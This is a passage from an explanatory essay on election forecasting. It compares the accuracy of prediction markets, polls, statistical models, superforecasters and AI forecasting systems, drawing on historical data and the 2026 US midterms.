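Erikson and Wlezien left market prices uncorrected because a price is already a forecast. Rothschild's *Forecasting Elections* (2009) reached a different result after correcting both prices and polls from the 2008 elections for their known biases. The corrected prices were more accurate than the corrected polls early in the campaign and in uncertain races. This comparison seems fairer, because a reader who knows that prices overrate long shots can adjust for that as easily as for an early poll lead. But Rothschild's data come from a single year, so the two papers don't settle which source is better months before a vote.

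### Prices with and without polls to read

Historians can use the New York betting records to compare bettors who had no scientific polls with later bettors who did. Erikson and Wlezien (2012), in *Markets vs. polls as election predictors*, collected late betting prices for 30 presidential elections between 1880 and 2008. They checked how closely these prices, and polls from the final week of each campaign, tracked the Democratic share of the vote.

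| Predictor | Elections | Correlation with the vote | Typical error when predicting the vote | Wrong favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, 1880–1932 (no scientific polls) | 14 | 0.96 | 2.30 points | 1916 |
| Prices, 1936–2008 (polls available) | 16 | 0.65 | 4.36 points | 1948, 1976, 2000 |
| Final-week polls, 1936–2008 | 19 | 0.91 | – | – |

Before representative polls existed, betting prices tracked the vote about as closely as modern polls do. But prices became worse predictors after polls arrived, and when Erikson and Wlezien used the final polls and the price together to predict the vote, the price did not improve the prediction. Where the two differed, prices "added error rather than further accuracy".

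In 1948 the polls showed Thomas Dewey beating Harry Truman, and a Dewey contract cost 89 cents, but Truman won. Bettors who had once judged elections for themselves now seemed to be repeating the polls, including their mistakes.

It is odd that better information would make a market worse. Erikson and Wlezien suggest that polls may have distorted the betting, and they note that the later markets had less trading. Sixteen elections are too few to show whether prices add a little information to the polls, since the two mostly move together. The prices also come from the end of each campaign, when traders have little left to foresee, so the result is weak evidence about prices in July. Wlezien told Croucher that Kalshi and Polymarket, which opened later, might do better. In 2024 their prices favored Trump more than the polls did, and he won.

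### How a model turns polls into a probability

Erikson and Wlezien's discount is a simple forecasting model. Professional models have more steps. Silver Bulletin has published a long description of its model, whose 2026 version, FLIPR, covers about 500 races for Congress and governor. The main steps are easier to follow in an invented Senate race where three polls have the Democrat ahead by 7, 4 and 1 points.

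1. **Average the polls.** With equal weights, the Democrat leads by 4. FLIPR would weight them, partly by sample size.
2. **Correct for each pollster's lean.** Suppose the firm that found the 7-point lead usually puts Democrats 3 points further ahead than other firms do. Its poll becomes a 4-point lead and the average falls to 3. FLIPR also starts from the assumption that a poll released by a campaign flatters its own candidate, which such polls have done by about 4 points on average. And it adjusts surveys of all registered voters to resemble the people likely to vote. In August 2026 that adjustment widened the Democrats' national lead from about 6.5 points to 8.
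3. **Add a prior,** an estimate that doesn't depend on the polls of this race. In presidential elections, the economy and the president's approval rating help to predict the vote beyond what early polls show. For Congress, FLIPR uses the partisan lean of the state or district, incumbency, fundraising and the candidates' experience, among other things. If these point to a Republican win by 1 point and the modeller gives them a quarter of the weight, the Democrat's lead becomes 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 1, or 2 points.
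4. **Estimate how wrong the lead could be.** In Silver's example, a candidate with a 3-point lead wins 88% of the time if the margin of error is 5 points and 72% of the time if it is 10. FLIPR widens the margin when the election is far off, polls are few, many voters are undecided, or the polls and the prior disagree.
5. **Simulate the elections.** FLIPR runs them 40,000 times, adding random errors to its estimates and recording who wins each seat. If Democrats take the Senate in 32,000 runs, their chance is 80%.

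The fifth step depends on whether the errors in different races are independent. Suppose a candidate leads by 2 points in each of three states and needs to win only one of them. Final margins scatter around the estimates with a standard deviation of 4 points, so the candidate has a 69% chance of winning each state.

If the errors are independent, the opponent needs three separate upsets. The chance of that is 0.31 × 0.31 × 0.31, or about 3%, so the leader wins about 97% of the time. If the polls are wrong by the same amount everywhere, an upset in one state means an upset in all three, so the opponent's chance is 31% and the leader's is 69%. In a mixed case, where the polls share an error with a standard deviation of 3.5 points and each state adds its own error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the leader's chance is about 84%.

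The same 2-point leads can therefore mean a 97%, 84% or 69% chance. The mixed case is the most realistic. In *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, Morris (2026) puts the polls' average miss since 1998 at about 2.8 points in either direction. If the misses follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.5 points.

In 2016, modellers using the same public polls gave Hillary Clinton final chances of winning that ranged from about 71%, at Nate Silver's FiveThirtyEight, to 99%, at the Princeton Election Consortium. The gap came largely from how much polling error they assumed the states would share. Trump then beat the polls in many states. Both forecasts had the wrong favourite, but the 71% forecast scores 0.50 on the Brier scale, where lower is better, and the 99% forecast scores 0.98.

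In each run, FLIPR draws one error that shifts every race in the country, another that affects similar places together (Catholic areas, for example), and others that apply to a single state or race. Silver wrote in 2025 that election models are still "highly sensitive" to assumptions about how races move together. Modellers have to estimate this from a small number of past elections, so it is probably the weakest part of any forecast.

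### When polls miss together

Shared errors have caused polling failures for as long as polls have existed. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* collected more than two million mailed ballots and predicted a comfortable win for Alf Landon over Franklin Roosevelt, who got about 61% of the vote. The sample was unrepresentative, so more ballots of the same kind would only have made the magazine more confident in the wrong answer. By 1948 professional pollsters were choosing respondents much more carefully, yet they still had Thomas Dewey ahead of Harry Truman, who won.

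More recent misses have been smaller but large enough to matter in close races. Gelman told Croucher that in the last three presidential elections the average poll put Democrats two or three points too high. The 2020 miss is the largest in Morris's data, which start in 1998. In 2020, polls had Democrats about 7 points ahead in the national House vote, which they won by 3 (Fisher 2026, *US midterms 2026*).

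The polls were fairly accurate in the 2018 and 2022 midterms, when Trump was not on the ballot. Gelman tentatively suggests that the occasional voters whom pollsters struggle to reach leaned Republican in recent presidential elections and often did not vote in midterms. Pollsters tried to fix this by weighting their samples to match how people had voted before or which party they favoured, and almost 70% of national polls did so by 2024.

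In 2026 the polling averages missed in the other direction, underestimating Democrats by a mean of 3.5 points, the fourth-largest miss since 1998. National polls in the last three weeks of the campaign had Democrats about 9 points ahead in the House vote, and by mid-November they were on course to win it by about 14. They also beat their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races.

Some of the state misses were much larger. *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026) compares final polling averages with the count on the following day. In the Texas Senate race, the Democrat, James Talarico, led by 2.6 points in the average and by 12.1 in the count. The averages had the wrong leader in the Texas governor's race and the South Carolina Senate race, both of which the Democrat won.

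Morris, who led FiveThirtyEight before it closed and now helps run the forecasting site FiftyPlusOne, blames the rules that pollsters use to decide who is likely to vote. If Democrats had been refusing to answer, the sample in his own poll should have looked too Republican. But among respondents who said they would definitely vote, Harris had beaten Trump by 5.2 points in 2024, nearly the same margin as in a large survey of people who actually voted in 2026. Those respondents also favoured Democrats for the House by 15.2 points, close to the result. Morris concludes that pollsters reached the right people and then filtered them badly, especially when they relied on whether someone had voted before.

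The explanation is plausible, but Morris chose the best-fitting group after the election. His final pre-election poll had Democrats up by 12. He admits that the test would also miss some kinds of refusal, for example if Trump voters who had switched sides were less willing to talk to pollsters. In September he had predicted the direction of the polling error, but he suspected the political weighting rather than the turnout filters.

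A shared error doesn't affect every pollster equally. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, ranked five organisations on six close Senate races. The New York Times/Siena poll missed by 2.1 points on average and Emerson by 7.2. Every miss of more than 5 points understated the Democrat. It would have been hard to pick the good pollsters in advance. VoteHub, which grades pollsters on their past work, had given an A to both Siena and InsiderAdvantage, but InsiderAdvantage finished fourth, while AtlasIntel, with a B, finished second.

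### What an outsider can check

Morris could look for the cause of the 2026 miss because anyone examining a poll can ask who answered, who was left out and how the pollster weighted the answers. A market price offers much less to examine. CJR's *A Bet Is Not a Poll* (2026) gives this as the main reason for journalists to treat prices with caution. Reporters can look at the sums traded or at suspicious bets, but they have no real way to check why a price is what it is.

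Brazil's presidential runoff in October 2026 shows the difference. On the morning of the vote, Polymarket and Kalshi both gave Flávio Bolsonaro roughly an 80% chance, and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won with 51.8%. An 80% favourite should lose one time in five, so this may have been bad luck. But if the price was wrong, no one can trace the error to a faulty step. The closest thing to an audit is a study of trading records, such as Crane and Strumpf's work on Kalshi in 2024, which was possible only because the exchange supplied the records.

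Modellers do find their own mistakes. FLIPR partly uses experts' ratings of individual races, and until late in the campaign these experts tend to assume that the country is evenly balanced. In August 2026 their ratings implied a national Democratic lead of about 2 points, while the model's own estimate was 7. The model was supposed to remove this bias, but Silver and his colleagues audited the code and found that some of the bias was still affecting the forecast. They fixed the error before the election.

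But openness also lets in fake polls, because anyone can send a poll to an aggregator. In October 2026 a supposed pollster called Wedgewood Polls admitted inventing its surveys after FiftyPlusOne caught it, but by then its numbers had appeared in several polling trackers and news reports, including *Newsweek*'s. Being able to inspect a forecast also doesn't make it accurate. Inspection helps most after a forecast has missed, or when two models disagree and a reader wants to know which assumption explains the difference.

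### Forecasts of Congress in 2026

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with a Senate majority of 56 to 44. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) lists the final forecasts.

| Source | Democratic House | Democratic Senate |
|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 76% |
| Kalshi | 94% | 75.5% |
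| The Economist | 92–93% | about 50% |

Most of these numbers follow from the polls and the history of shared error. Democrats needed to win the national vote by about 4 points to take the House, according to estimates that Fisher cites, and the polls had them ahead by about 9. Republicans needed to beat the polls by about 5 points to stop them. If shared errors have a standard deviation of 3.5 points and are equally likely to favour either party, the chance of that was 8%, so Democrats had a 92% chance of taking the House.

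One projection had Republicans keeping control of the Senate if they did two or three points better than the polls. The same calculation gives Democrats a 72% to 80% chance of winning control. Both exchanges and both leading models are within a few points of these rough figures.

The Economist's Senate forecast was the exception. The Economist had the same public polls, so the difference must come mostly from what its model added to them. A forecaster who expected polls to overstate Democrats by two or three points, as they had in three recent presidential elections, would also have arrived at about 50%, although The Economist may have had other reasons.

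In its own scoring, FiftyPlusOne came first on the House, with a Brier score of 0.0003, and second on the Senate, with 0.043, behind Silver Bulletin (0.032) and ahead of Polymarket (0.056) and Kalshi (0.060). These scores are easy to check from the table, but they rank the sources by how much they favoured the Democrats. In 2024 the same kind of scoring rewarded whoever leaned toward Trump. The polls' 3.5-point miss also happened to help the favourite. Had it gone the other way, the Senate would probably have stayed Republican, and The Economist's 50-50 forecast would have been the best in the table.

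FiftyPlusOne also reports that its forecasts of chamber control beat Kalshi's on all 95 days from August 1. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each day is scored against the same two results.

The New York Times independently compared the accuracy of prediction markets and forecasts in individual races. The markets did no better than the forecasts for most of the campaign, then did better near Election Day as polls and forecasts became stale, according to the Times, as quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026). Morris (2026) reports in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* that FiftyPlusOne had the best record over the whole period.

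Some defenders of models go further and argue that traders follow the models. The 2026 numbers are consistent with this. Webull's *Nate Silver's New Election Model Makes Democrats Favorites to Flip Senate* reports that Silver's model gave Democrats a 57.3% chance of winning the Senate when it launched in August, against 53% on Polymarket. The model was still 6 points above Polymarket at the end. But a consistent gap doesn't show that the model moved first. If traders were following it, Polymarket's price should tend to rise in the days after the model's forecast rises, and not the other way round. Both may have been responding to the same polls, with the traders a little more doubtful about them.

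## The case for skilled forecasters and for combining sources

Someone who saw Silver's model at 82% and Polymarket at 76% for a Democratic Senate could have averaged the two, or asked people with good forecasting records who had looked at both. Those who favour this third approach think that picking good forecasters and combining their answers well matters more than choosing between trading and modelling.

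### Why averaging helps

Suppose one forecaster predicts that a candidate will get 54% of the vote, another predicts 49%, and the candidate gets 51%. The forecasts miss by 3 points and 2 points in opposite directions, so their average of 51.5% misses by only half a point. If the second forecaster had predicted 53%, both would have been too high, and the average of 53.5% would have missed by 2.5 points, halfway between the two misses.

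Over many elections, the gain depends on how often the errors fall on opposite sides. If each forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 4 points and their correlation is ρ (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), the average of the two has a standard deviation of

4 × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

Averaging two forecasts that are each typically off by 4 points gives an error of 2.8 points if their errors are unrelated, 3.5 if the correlation is 0.5, and 4 if the errors are identical. At a correlation of 0.5, adding more forecasters of the same kind never brings the error below 2.8 points, which is the error from averaging just two forecasters whose errors are unrelated. This is the argument for combining sources that use different data and methods.

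The same logic works for probabilities. If one source gives 80% and another gives 40%, the average is 60%. If the event happens, the two sources have a mean Brier score of 0.20 and the average forecast scores 0.16. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.40 and 0.36. The average forecast scores 0.04 better either way, because the gain is always a quarter of the squared gap between the two forecasts. For Silver's 82% and Polymarket's 76%, the gain is only 0.0009, so averaging them made little difference.

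An average of forecasts can be less accurate than the best forecast in it. If one forecaster's typical error is 2 points and another's is 6, the average of the two has a typical error of about 3.2 even when their errors are unrelated. Anyone who knew which forecaster was better would do better to use only that one. But this is hard to know in advance, since FiveThirtyEight was more accurate than the markets in 2022 and less accurate in 2024.

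### PollyVote and asking voters who will win

The longest-running test of averaging in American elections is PollyVote, which Andreas Graefe, J. Scott Armstrong and two colleagues have used for presidential races since 2004. They group forecasts by type (polls, prediction markets, expert judgement and statistical models), average within each type, and then average the types with equal weights. Their 2014 paper on the six elections from 1992 to 2012 found that the combination was more accurate on average than any single type. Its error was also 16% to 59% smaller than that of the typical individual forecast. The first result is more impressive, because an average can't have a larger error than its members have on average, so some of the second gain was guaranteed.

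PollyVote's combined forecast has since missed in the way we would expect when its parts share errors. In 2016 it gave Hillary Clinton about 52.5% of the two-party vote, and she got 51.1%. In 2024 it forecast that Harris would narrowly win the popular vote, but Trump won it. Polls feed into nearly every part of PollyVote, directly or through the people who read them, so when polls overstate support for Democrats, the other parts mostly do too.

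Graefe has also argued for surveys that ask people who they expect to win instead of how they will vote. He found that most respondents picked the winner in 193 (89%) of 217 such surveys from 1932 to 2012. Over the last 100 days of the seven campaigns from 1988 to 2012, forecasts based on these answers had errors 51% smaller than those of same-day polls and 6% smaller than those of prediction markets. A plausible reason is that respondents draw on what they know about relatives, neighbours and colleagues, so a thousand answers reflect the intentions of far more than a thousand voters.

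But the 217 surveys cover only 21 elections, and respondents also read the news. Most respondents expected Dewey to win in 1948 and Clinton in 2016, and in autumn 2024 Gallup found that more Americans expected Harris to win than Trump. Asking people who they expect to win therefore tends to fail in the same years as the polls, which limits what it can add to them.

### A randomised test of markets and scored forecasters

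Comparisons between election sources always mix the effects of the method with those of the people using it. The Good Judgment Project, a University of Pennsylvania research team that included Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, separated the two by experiment. It was competing in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015.

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, reports results for 261 events from an experiment that randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to one of two forecasting systems over two seasons. In a prediction market, people traded contracts for play money. In what the paper calls a prediction poll, people stated probabilities, alone or in teams. The organisers ranked traders by earnings and poll participants by Brier score.

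In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities. The team polls beat the market only after the researchers had processed the answers in three steps:

1. They gave less weight to old forecasts.
2. They gave more weight to people with better records.
3. They recalibrated the combined probability.

With these steps, prediction polls had errors 10% to 20% smaller than the market's, Atanasov wrote in *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* in Scientific American. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions.

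The third step usually means pushing the average away from 50%. Suppose ten people each hold a different piece of evidence that an event will happen, and each one says 70%. Someone with all ten pieces would be surer than that, but the average is still 70%. The researchers corrected for this with the formula

p̂ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where p is the average, and any value of a above 1 makes the forecast more extreme. They later used a = 1.32 for their best teams, which turns 70% into 75%.

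Market prices and traders' stated beliefs also contain partly different information. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) had traders state a probability before each trade. Combining these probabilities with the market price gave significantly better forecasts than the price alone, so the trades had not fully conveyed what the traders knew.

### Choosing the people

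The 2017 experiment left out the superforecasters. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) covers them, using the tournament's fourth season. To qualify as a superforecaster, a person had to finish in the top 2% of their group in an earlier season. The researchers put 122 superforecasters into a market and 139 into teams that stated probabilities, and ran the same two systems with more than 400 ordinary forecasters in each. They scored all four groups on 136 questions.

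| System | Ordinary forecasters | Elite forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team prediction poll | 0.203 | 0.156 |

(These scores use the doubled version of the Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2.)

Choosing elite forecasters improved the score by about 21%, far more than luck would explain. The difference between markets and polls was a third as large, could easily have been chance, and was partly due to how the forecasts were processed. When the researchers made the elite market's prices more extreme, using the same a = 1.32, its score improved from 0.173 to 0.161, which nearly closed the gap with the polls.

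Selecting good forecasters also mattered more than processing their forecasts. A simple average of the elite teams' forecasts scored 0.166, better than the ordinary teams' forecasts did after all three processing steps. The number of forecasters mattered even less. Two elite teams, with 24 to 28 people between them, scored 0.176 with a simple average, while more than 300 ordinary forecasters scored 0.228. The elite groups' whole advantage came from better distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, as they were no better calibrated than the ordinary groups.

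One weakness is that the elite forecasters were not randomly assigned to the two systems. Of the 107 who were already superforecasters the season before, 85 chose to stay in the teams. This makes the comparison between markets and polls less reliable, though it hardly affects the comparison between elite and ordinary forecasters.

Among the tournament's ordinary participants, rankings correlated at 0.38 from one season to the next in the polls but only 0.20 in the markets, presumably because a single large bet can greatly raise or lower a trader's ranking. This suggests that a scored record of stated probabilities is better evidence of forecasting skill than a trading profit.

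A typical market in the tournament had about 80 traders per question, who traded with play money. Atanasov concedes that real stakes and thousands of traders might have improved the market's performance. Most questions settled within a few months, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts of distant events. Forecasting skill may not carry over to every subject, and Astral Codex Ten notes that AI experts have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters.

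Popular accounts have oversold superforecasters by claiming that they beat intelligence analysts by 30%. According to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, that gap came partly from the Good Judgment Project's better way of combining forecasts. When both groups used prediction markets, they did about equally well.

### Superforecasters and Polymarket in the 2026 Senate races

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, published *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) the day after the midterms. It covers 16 races, using forecasts and prices from the day before the vote. The superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.086 and Polymarket's was 0.101, assuming that the Democrat, Mary Peltola, won Alaska, where the count was unfinished. If she lost, the scores were 0.108 and 0.130.

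On the eve of the election, the two sources favoured different candidates only in Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the Democrat, Josh Turek, a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%. Turek won. In Kansas, a week before the vote, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 38%. Polymarket had risen to 53% by the eve of the election, and the Democrat won.

Five races account for the whole gap:

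| Race (all won by the Democrat) | Superforecasters | Polymarket | Superforecasters' gain in that race's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 43% | 0.095 |
| South Carolina | 30% | 26% | 0.058 |
| Ohio | 85% | 74% | 0.045 |
| Michigan | 84% | 75% | 0.037 |
| Kansas | 55% | 53% | 0.018 |

These gains add up to 0.25, or 0.016 per race when averaged over all 16 races. That is slightly more than the difference between the two averages, because Polymarket did better in some of the other races. In all five races, the superforecasters leaned further toward the Democrat than Polymarket did, in a year when the polls understated Democrats almost everywhere. If Republicans had won Iowa and South Carolina, Polymarket would have come out slightly ahead.

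Good Judgment also scored its own forecasters. It chose the 16 races, the day and the opponent, and it might not have published the result if its forecasters had lost. Morris's site, FiftyPlusOne, likewise ranked its own House forecasts first. This doesn't make the arithmetic wrong, but readers see more of the comparisons that flattered the people who made them. In Good Judgment's favour, it picked a day when markets are hard to beat. The New York Times analysis that Political Wire quoted found that markets did best relative to other forecasts near Election Day.

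The superforecasters could also see Polymarket's prices, while their own forecasts went to paying subscribers. A forecaster can start from the market price and change it only with good reason. If the changes are right more often than wrong, the forecaster beats the market, as the superforecasters did here. Their forecasts are useful to anyone who wants the best available number, but the result doesn't show that the panel could replace the market, because the market is one of the panel's sources.

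### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems that search the news and estimate probabilities now compete with the best human forecasters. Metaculus runs a forecasting contest, the Metaculus Cup, with about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and an AI came third. In July, Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that an AI would win the summer Cup, Astral Codex Ten reported. No AI had won before September, when AI systems took the top two places, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

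Fifty questions leave a lot of room for luck. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, one of the competing AI companies, wrote in August that such tournaments are "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he still concluded that the machines were close, though he had argued a year earlier that they were not. He credits their speed, since an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week.

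The Metaculus comparison between ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots is more careful, because both teams answer the same questions. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. If the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one more than nine times in ten. Wilson also tried a team of all 274 bots, which trailed the professionals by 12 points. As in the IARPA tournament, a small selected group beat a large unselected one.

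The sharpest dispute concerns ForecastBench, a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute runs to compare AI systems with superforecasters. In October 2025 superforecasters still led the best model. A reader of the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) objected that the comparison was unfair to the AI because it pitted a single model against the median of a crowd. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had caught up. Cassi, the leading system on questions taken from forecasting platforms, ranked slightly above the superforecasters, but the institute cautioned that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

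Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, replied in *Not So Fast* with four main objections:

- The human scores come from a single round in July 2024, while the AI systems keep improving.
- The superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated, although teamwork and updating are a large part of their method.
- Many questions can be settled from sports or climate databases, and don't resemble the messy problems that clients bring.
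- Some models copy market prices. The forecasts of one, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt.

The first two objections are strong, and the IARPA experiments support the second. The copying objection also applies to the humans. Dominus (2026) notes in *The Copier Line* that the superforecasters saw the market price for every such question too, and that one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

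ForecastBench converts Brier scores to a scale on which constant 50% forecasts get 50 and perfect foresight gets 100. Dominus then calculated that in August 2026, someone who submitted the displayed price unchanged would have scored 70.9, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly worse than the price. None was clearly better after Dominus allowed for the number of tests, though Cassi and the superforecasters came closest.

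The institute's baseline models, which lack the tools that outside entrants use, scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. So those models got nearly all their accuracy on these questions from the market, and would have scored higher by copying its price exactly.

The institute had already announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would replace the two-year-old baseline. Good Judgment expects the new baseline to become outdated too, and wants a continuing contest in which people work in teams and update their forecasts as the news changes.

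## When do market prices know more than the polls?

Superforecasters and AI systems often start from a market price and adjust it. In an election, this is better than relying on the polls only if the price contains information the polls don't, and the evidence on that conflicts. Erikson and Wlezien found that late betting prices since 1936 added no information to the final polls. But in the 2024 national race, every market that Crane and Strumpf scored beat every poll-based model.

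Both results can be right, since traders who disagree with the polls sometimes know more and are sometimes mistaken. Which is more likely seems to depend on the contest, and the markets' failures help show how.

### Failures from 2016 to 2026

The final polls before the United Kingdom's June 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union were close, but Remain was a strong favourite in the betting when voting ended. Leave won with 51.9%. A study of the night of the count by Tom Auld and Oliver Linton, cited in Asterisk, found that the betting markets were inefficient at absorbing new information. So traders were overconfident before the count and then slow to react to the results.

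The 2022 US midterms are a clearer case, because a good model was available for comparison. Polls had overstated support for Democrats in 2016 and 2020, and many traders bet that they would again. FiveThirtyEight's model stuck closer to the polls, which turned out to be fairly accurate, and Democrats kept the Senate. *What can we learn from scoring different election forecasts?*, a post by the blogger firstsigma, compares forecasts from the day before the vote. Some of the probabilities below come directly from the post, and the others are calculated from ratios it reports.

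| Source | Chance of a Republican Senate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weighted by track record | 46% | 0.21 |
| FiveThirtyEight | 58% | 0.34 |
| Manifold (play money) | 58% | 0.34 |
| Polymarket | 66% | 0.44 |
| PredictIt | about 70% | 0.49 |
| Manifold's separate tournament | 74% | 0.55 |

*Loss for Prediction Markets in the Election*, on the economics blog arpitrage, scored forecasts for eight Senate races and for control of the chamber. FiveThirtyEight had a lower (better) Brier score than PredictIt a week, two days and one day before the vote.

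The two Manifold markets in the table used nearly the same trading rules but ended up 16 points apart. On the main site, firstsigma held the largest bet on a Democratic Senate, on the assumption that FiveThirtyEight was right, which pulled the price toward its model's forecast. The tournament had different users, none of whom bet as much on that side. Who was trading seems to have mattered more than the market's design.

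According to arpitrage, prediction markets leaned more Republican than FiveThirtyEight in 2018 and 2020 as well, and this helped them in both years. It helped again in 2024. In 2026 both exchanges gave Democrats a slightly lower chance of winning the Senate than the two leading models did, and Democrats won easily. If traders could foresee each year's polling error, they should sometimes have leaned toward Democrats. A constant Republican lean helps whenever the polls happen to overstate Democrats, so it looks more like habit than information, though five elections are too few to be sure.

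The best-known failures of 2026 were in single contests. *Prediction markets’ reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes the first three in this table, and Croucher describes the other two.

| Contest | Market price before the vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Republican primary, Kentucky's 4th District | Thomas Massie about 75% to win | Lost to Ed Gallrein, whom Trump backed |
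| Los Angeles mayoral primary | Spencer Pratt about 75% to reach the general election | Finished third |
| Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin | Francesca Hong about 95% to win | Lost to David Crowley by less than half a point |
| Democratic Senate primary, Florida | Angie Nixon below 10% to win | Won |
| Brazilian presidential runoff | Flávio Bolsonaro about 80% to win | Lost to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva |

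The failure in Wisconsin was different from the one in 2022. The polls also had Hong well ahead, so traders repeated the polls' mistake with extreme confidence. Polymarket boasted on X that Hong had a 96% chance, then deleted the post after the result.

### What a run of upsets would show

Kalshi's founders defended the Wisconsin price. One of them, Luana Lopes Lara, wrote, "5% is not 0%." They have a point about any single race, since one loss is weak evidence that the price was wrong.

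Suppose that before Brazil's runoff, someone was 90% confident in the market prices but suspected that favourites priced at 80% really win only 60% of the time. If the suspicion is right, an upset is twice as likely (40% against 20%), so Bolsonaro's loss should lower their confidence in the prices to about 82%.

Several upsets are stronger evidence against market prices than one upset, but only if nobody picked them for being upsets. If all five prices in the table were right, taking Nixon's as 8%, the chance of all five results was 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.08 × 0.20, or 1 in 20,000. This low figure is almost no evidence against the prices, because journalists listed these contests after the favourites had lost, and the exchanges priced hundreds of others.

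A fair test uses a list of contests chosen in advance and includes the favourites who won as well as those who lost. If the prices are right, about four of twenty independent favourites priced at 80% should lose. Eight or more would lose only 3% of the time, so that would be good evidence that the prices were too high. If none lost, which should happen about 1% of the time, the prices were probably too low.

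*Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?* (Yglesias, 2026) compares market prices with results in every primary that Kalshi or Polymarket had listed. Candidates priced at 75% won about 75% of the time, and the main flaw was a small bias toward long shots. There were upsets, but the prices were fairly well calibrated overall.

Markets can be well calibrated even if they only copy the polls. Yglesias found their record hard to tell apart from simply assuming the polls are right. A simple hit rate is even less informative. According to Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026), a person familiar with the matter said Polymarket's 2026 election forecasts were about 98% accurate. Most seats in Congress are safe for one party, so anyone who backed the usual winner everywhere would also have a high hit rate.

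### Polls, surprises and private information

The best recent example of traders beating the polls is the March 2026 Democratic Senate primary in Texas, which James Talarico won. Decision Desk HQ's polling average had Jasmine Crockett ahead of him for nearly the whole campaign. *Prediction Markets Picked Texas Democratic Primary Winner But Missed on GOP Race* (Lovinger, 2026) reports that traders put Crockett's chance of winning below 40% within a week of her entering the race in December, and kept it there for much of the campaign.

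Primaries are hard to poll because voters can't fall back on party loyalty and few of them turn out. This allowed traders in Texas to do better than the polls. Traders in Wisconsin had the same opportunity but did no better, and even in Texas traders got the Republican race wrong on the same night. Market prices can therefore add information when polls are weak, but they don't always.

Markets add less when good polls are plentiful. This fits the New York Times analysis quoted by Political Wire, in which markets did better than forecasts only near Election Day. Williams (2026) likewise reported in *Prediction markets vs. polls* that markets mostly did better than late polls at identifying the winners of several key races.

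Rajiv Sethi, the economist who led *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, said on Morris's podcast, Strength In Numbers, that market prices would probably become more volatile and less accurate if public polls became scarcer.

Traders can also pay for their own polls. Théo, Polymarket's largest Trump backer in 2024, commissioned surveys from the Trafalgar Group, a polling firm, so the price could contain information that no public model had. But few traders stake enough to make a private poll worth buying, and a private poll can be wrong in the same way as a public one.

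Inside information is otherwise limited in elections, because nobody knows what millions of voters will do, but it matters more for other questions that exchanges now list. In 2024, 92% of the markets on congressional races asked who would win. By August 2026 only 55% did, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026), and the rest covered things like turnout, endorsements and whether someone would run. A politician who has decided to run can trade on that knowledge, which makes the price more accurate at the expense of whoever takes the other side. Kalshi suspended six candidates during the 2026 campaign for betting on their own races, though a candidate may place such a bet only to show support.

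The case for markets is stronger after sudden, unusual news. When Joe Biden withdrew from the 2024 race, modellers needed weeks to update their models, while traders could reprice the race at once. Generalising from this in his post on *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Gelman expects markets to do better with one-of-a-kind information and models with numbers that arrive regularly. For example, a surprising poll from Iowa came out a few days before the 2024 vote. A model can work out how much that poll should change the forecast for Iowa and similar states, which is hard to do by intuition.

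Gelman suggests starting from the market's odds and, when a new poll comes out, using the shift in public forecasts to judge how far the odds should move.

A reader of the blog objected that nobody explains how bettors could handle such events better than the best modellers, unless some bettors had inside information. Gelman claimed only that the bettors' estimate was "better than nothing", because the models did not include the possibility that a candidate would drop out. He offers no scores for how well traders priced Biden's exit.

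### How much money, and whose

*Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds* most directly tests whether busy markets do better than quiet ones. Sethi, Seager and colleagues compared Polymarket with the models of FiveThirtyEight, *The Economist* and Silver Bulletin from early August 2024 to Election Day. They applied their profit test to the presidency, the popular vote, 15 competitive states, 11 Senate races and 13 House races.

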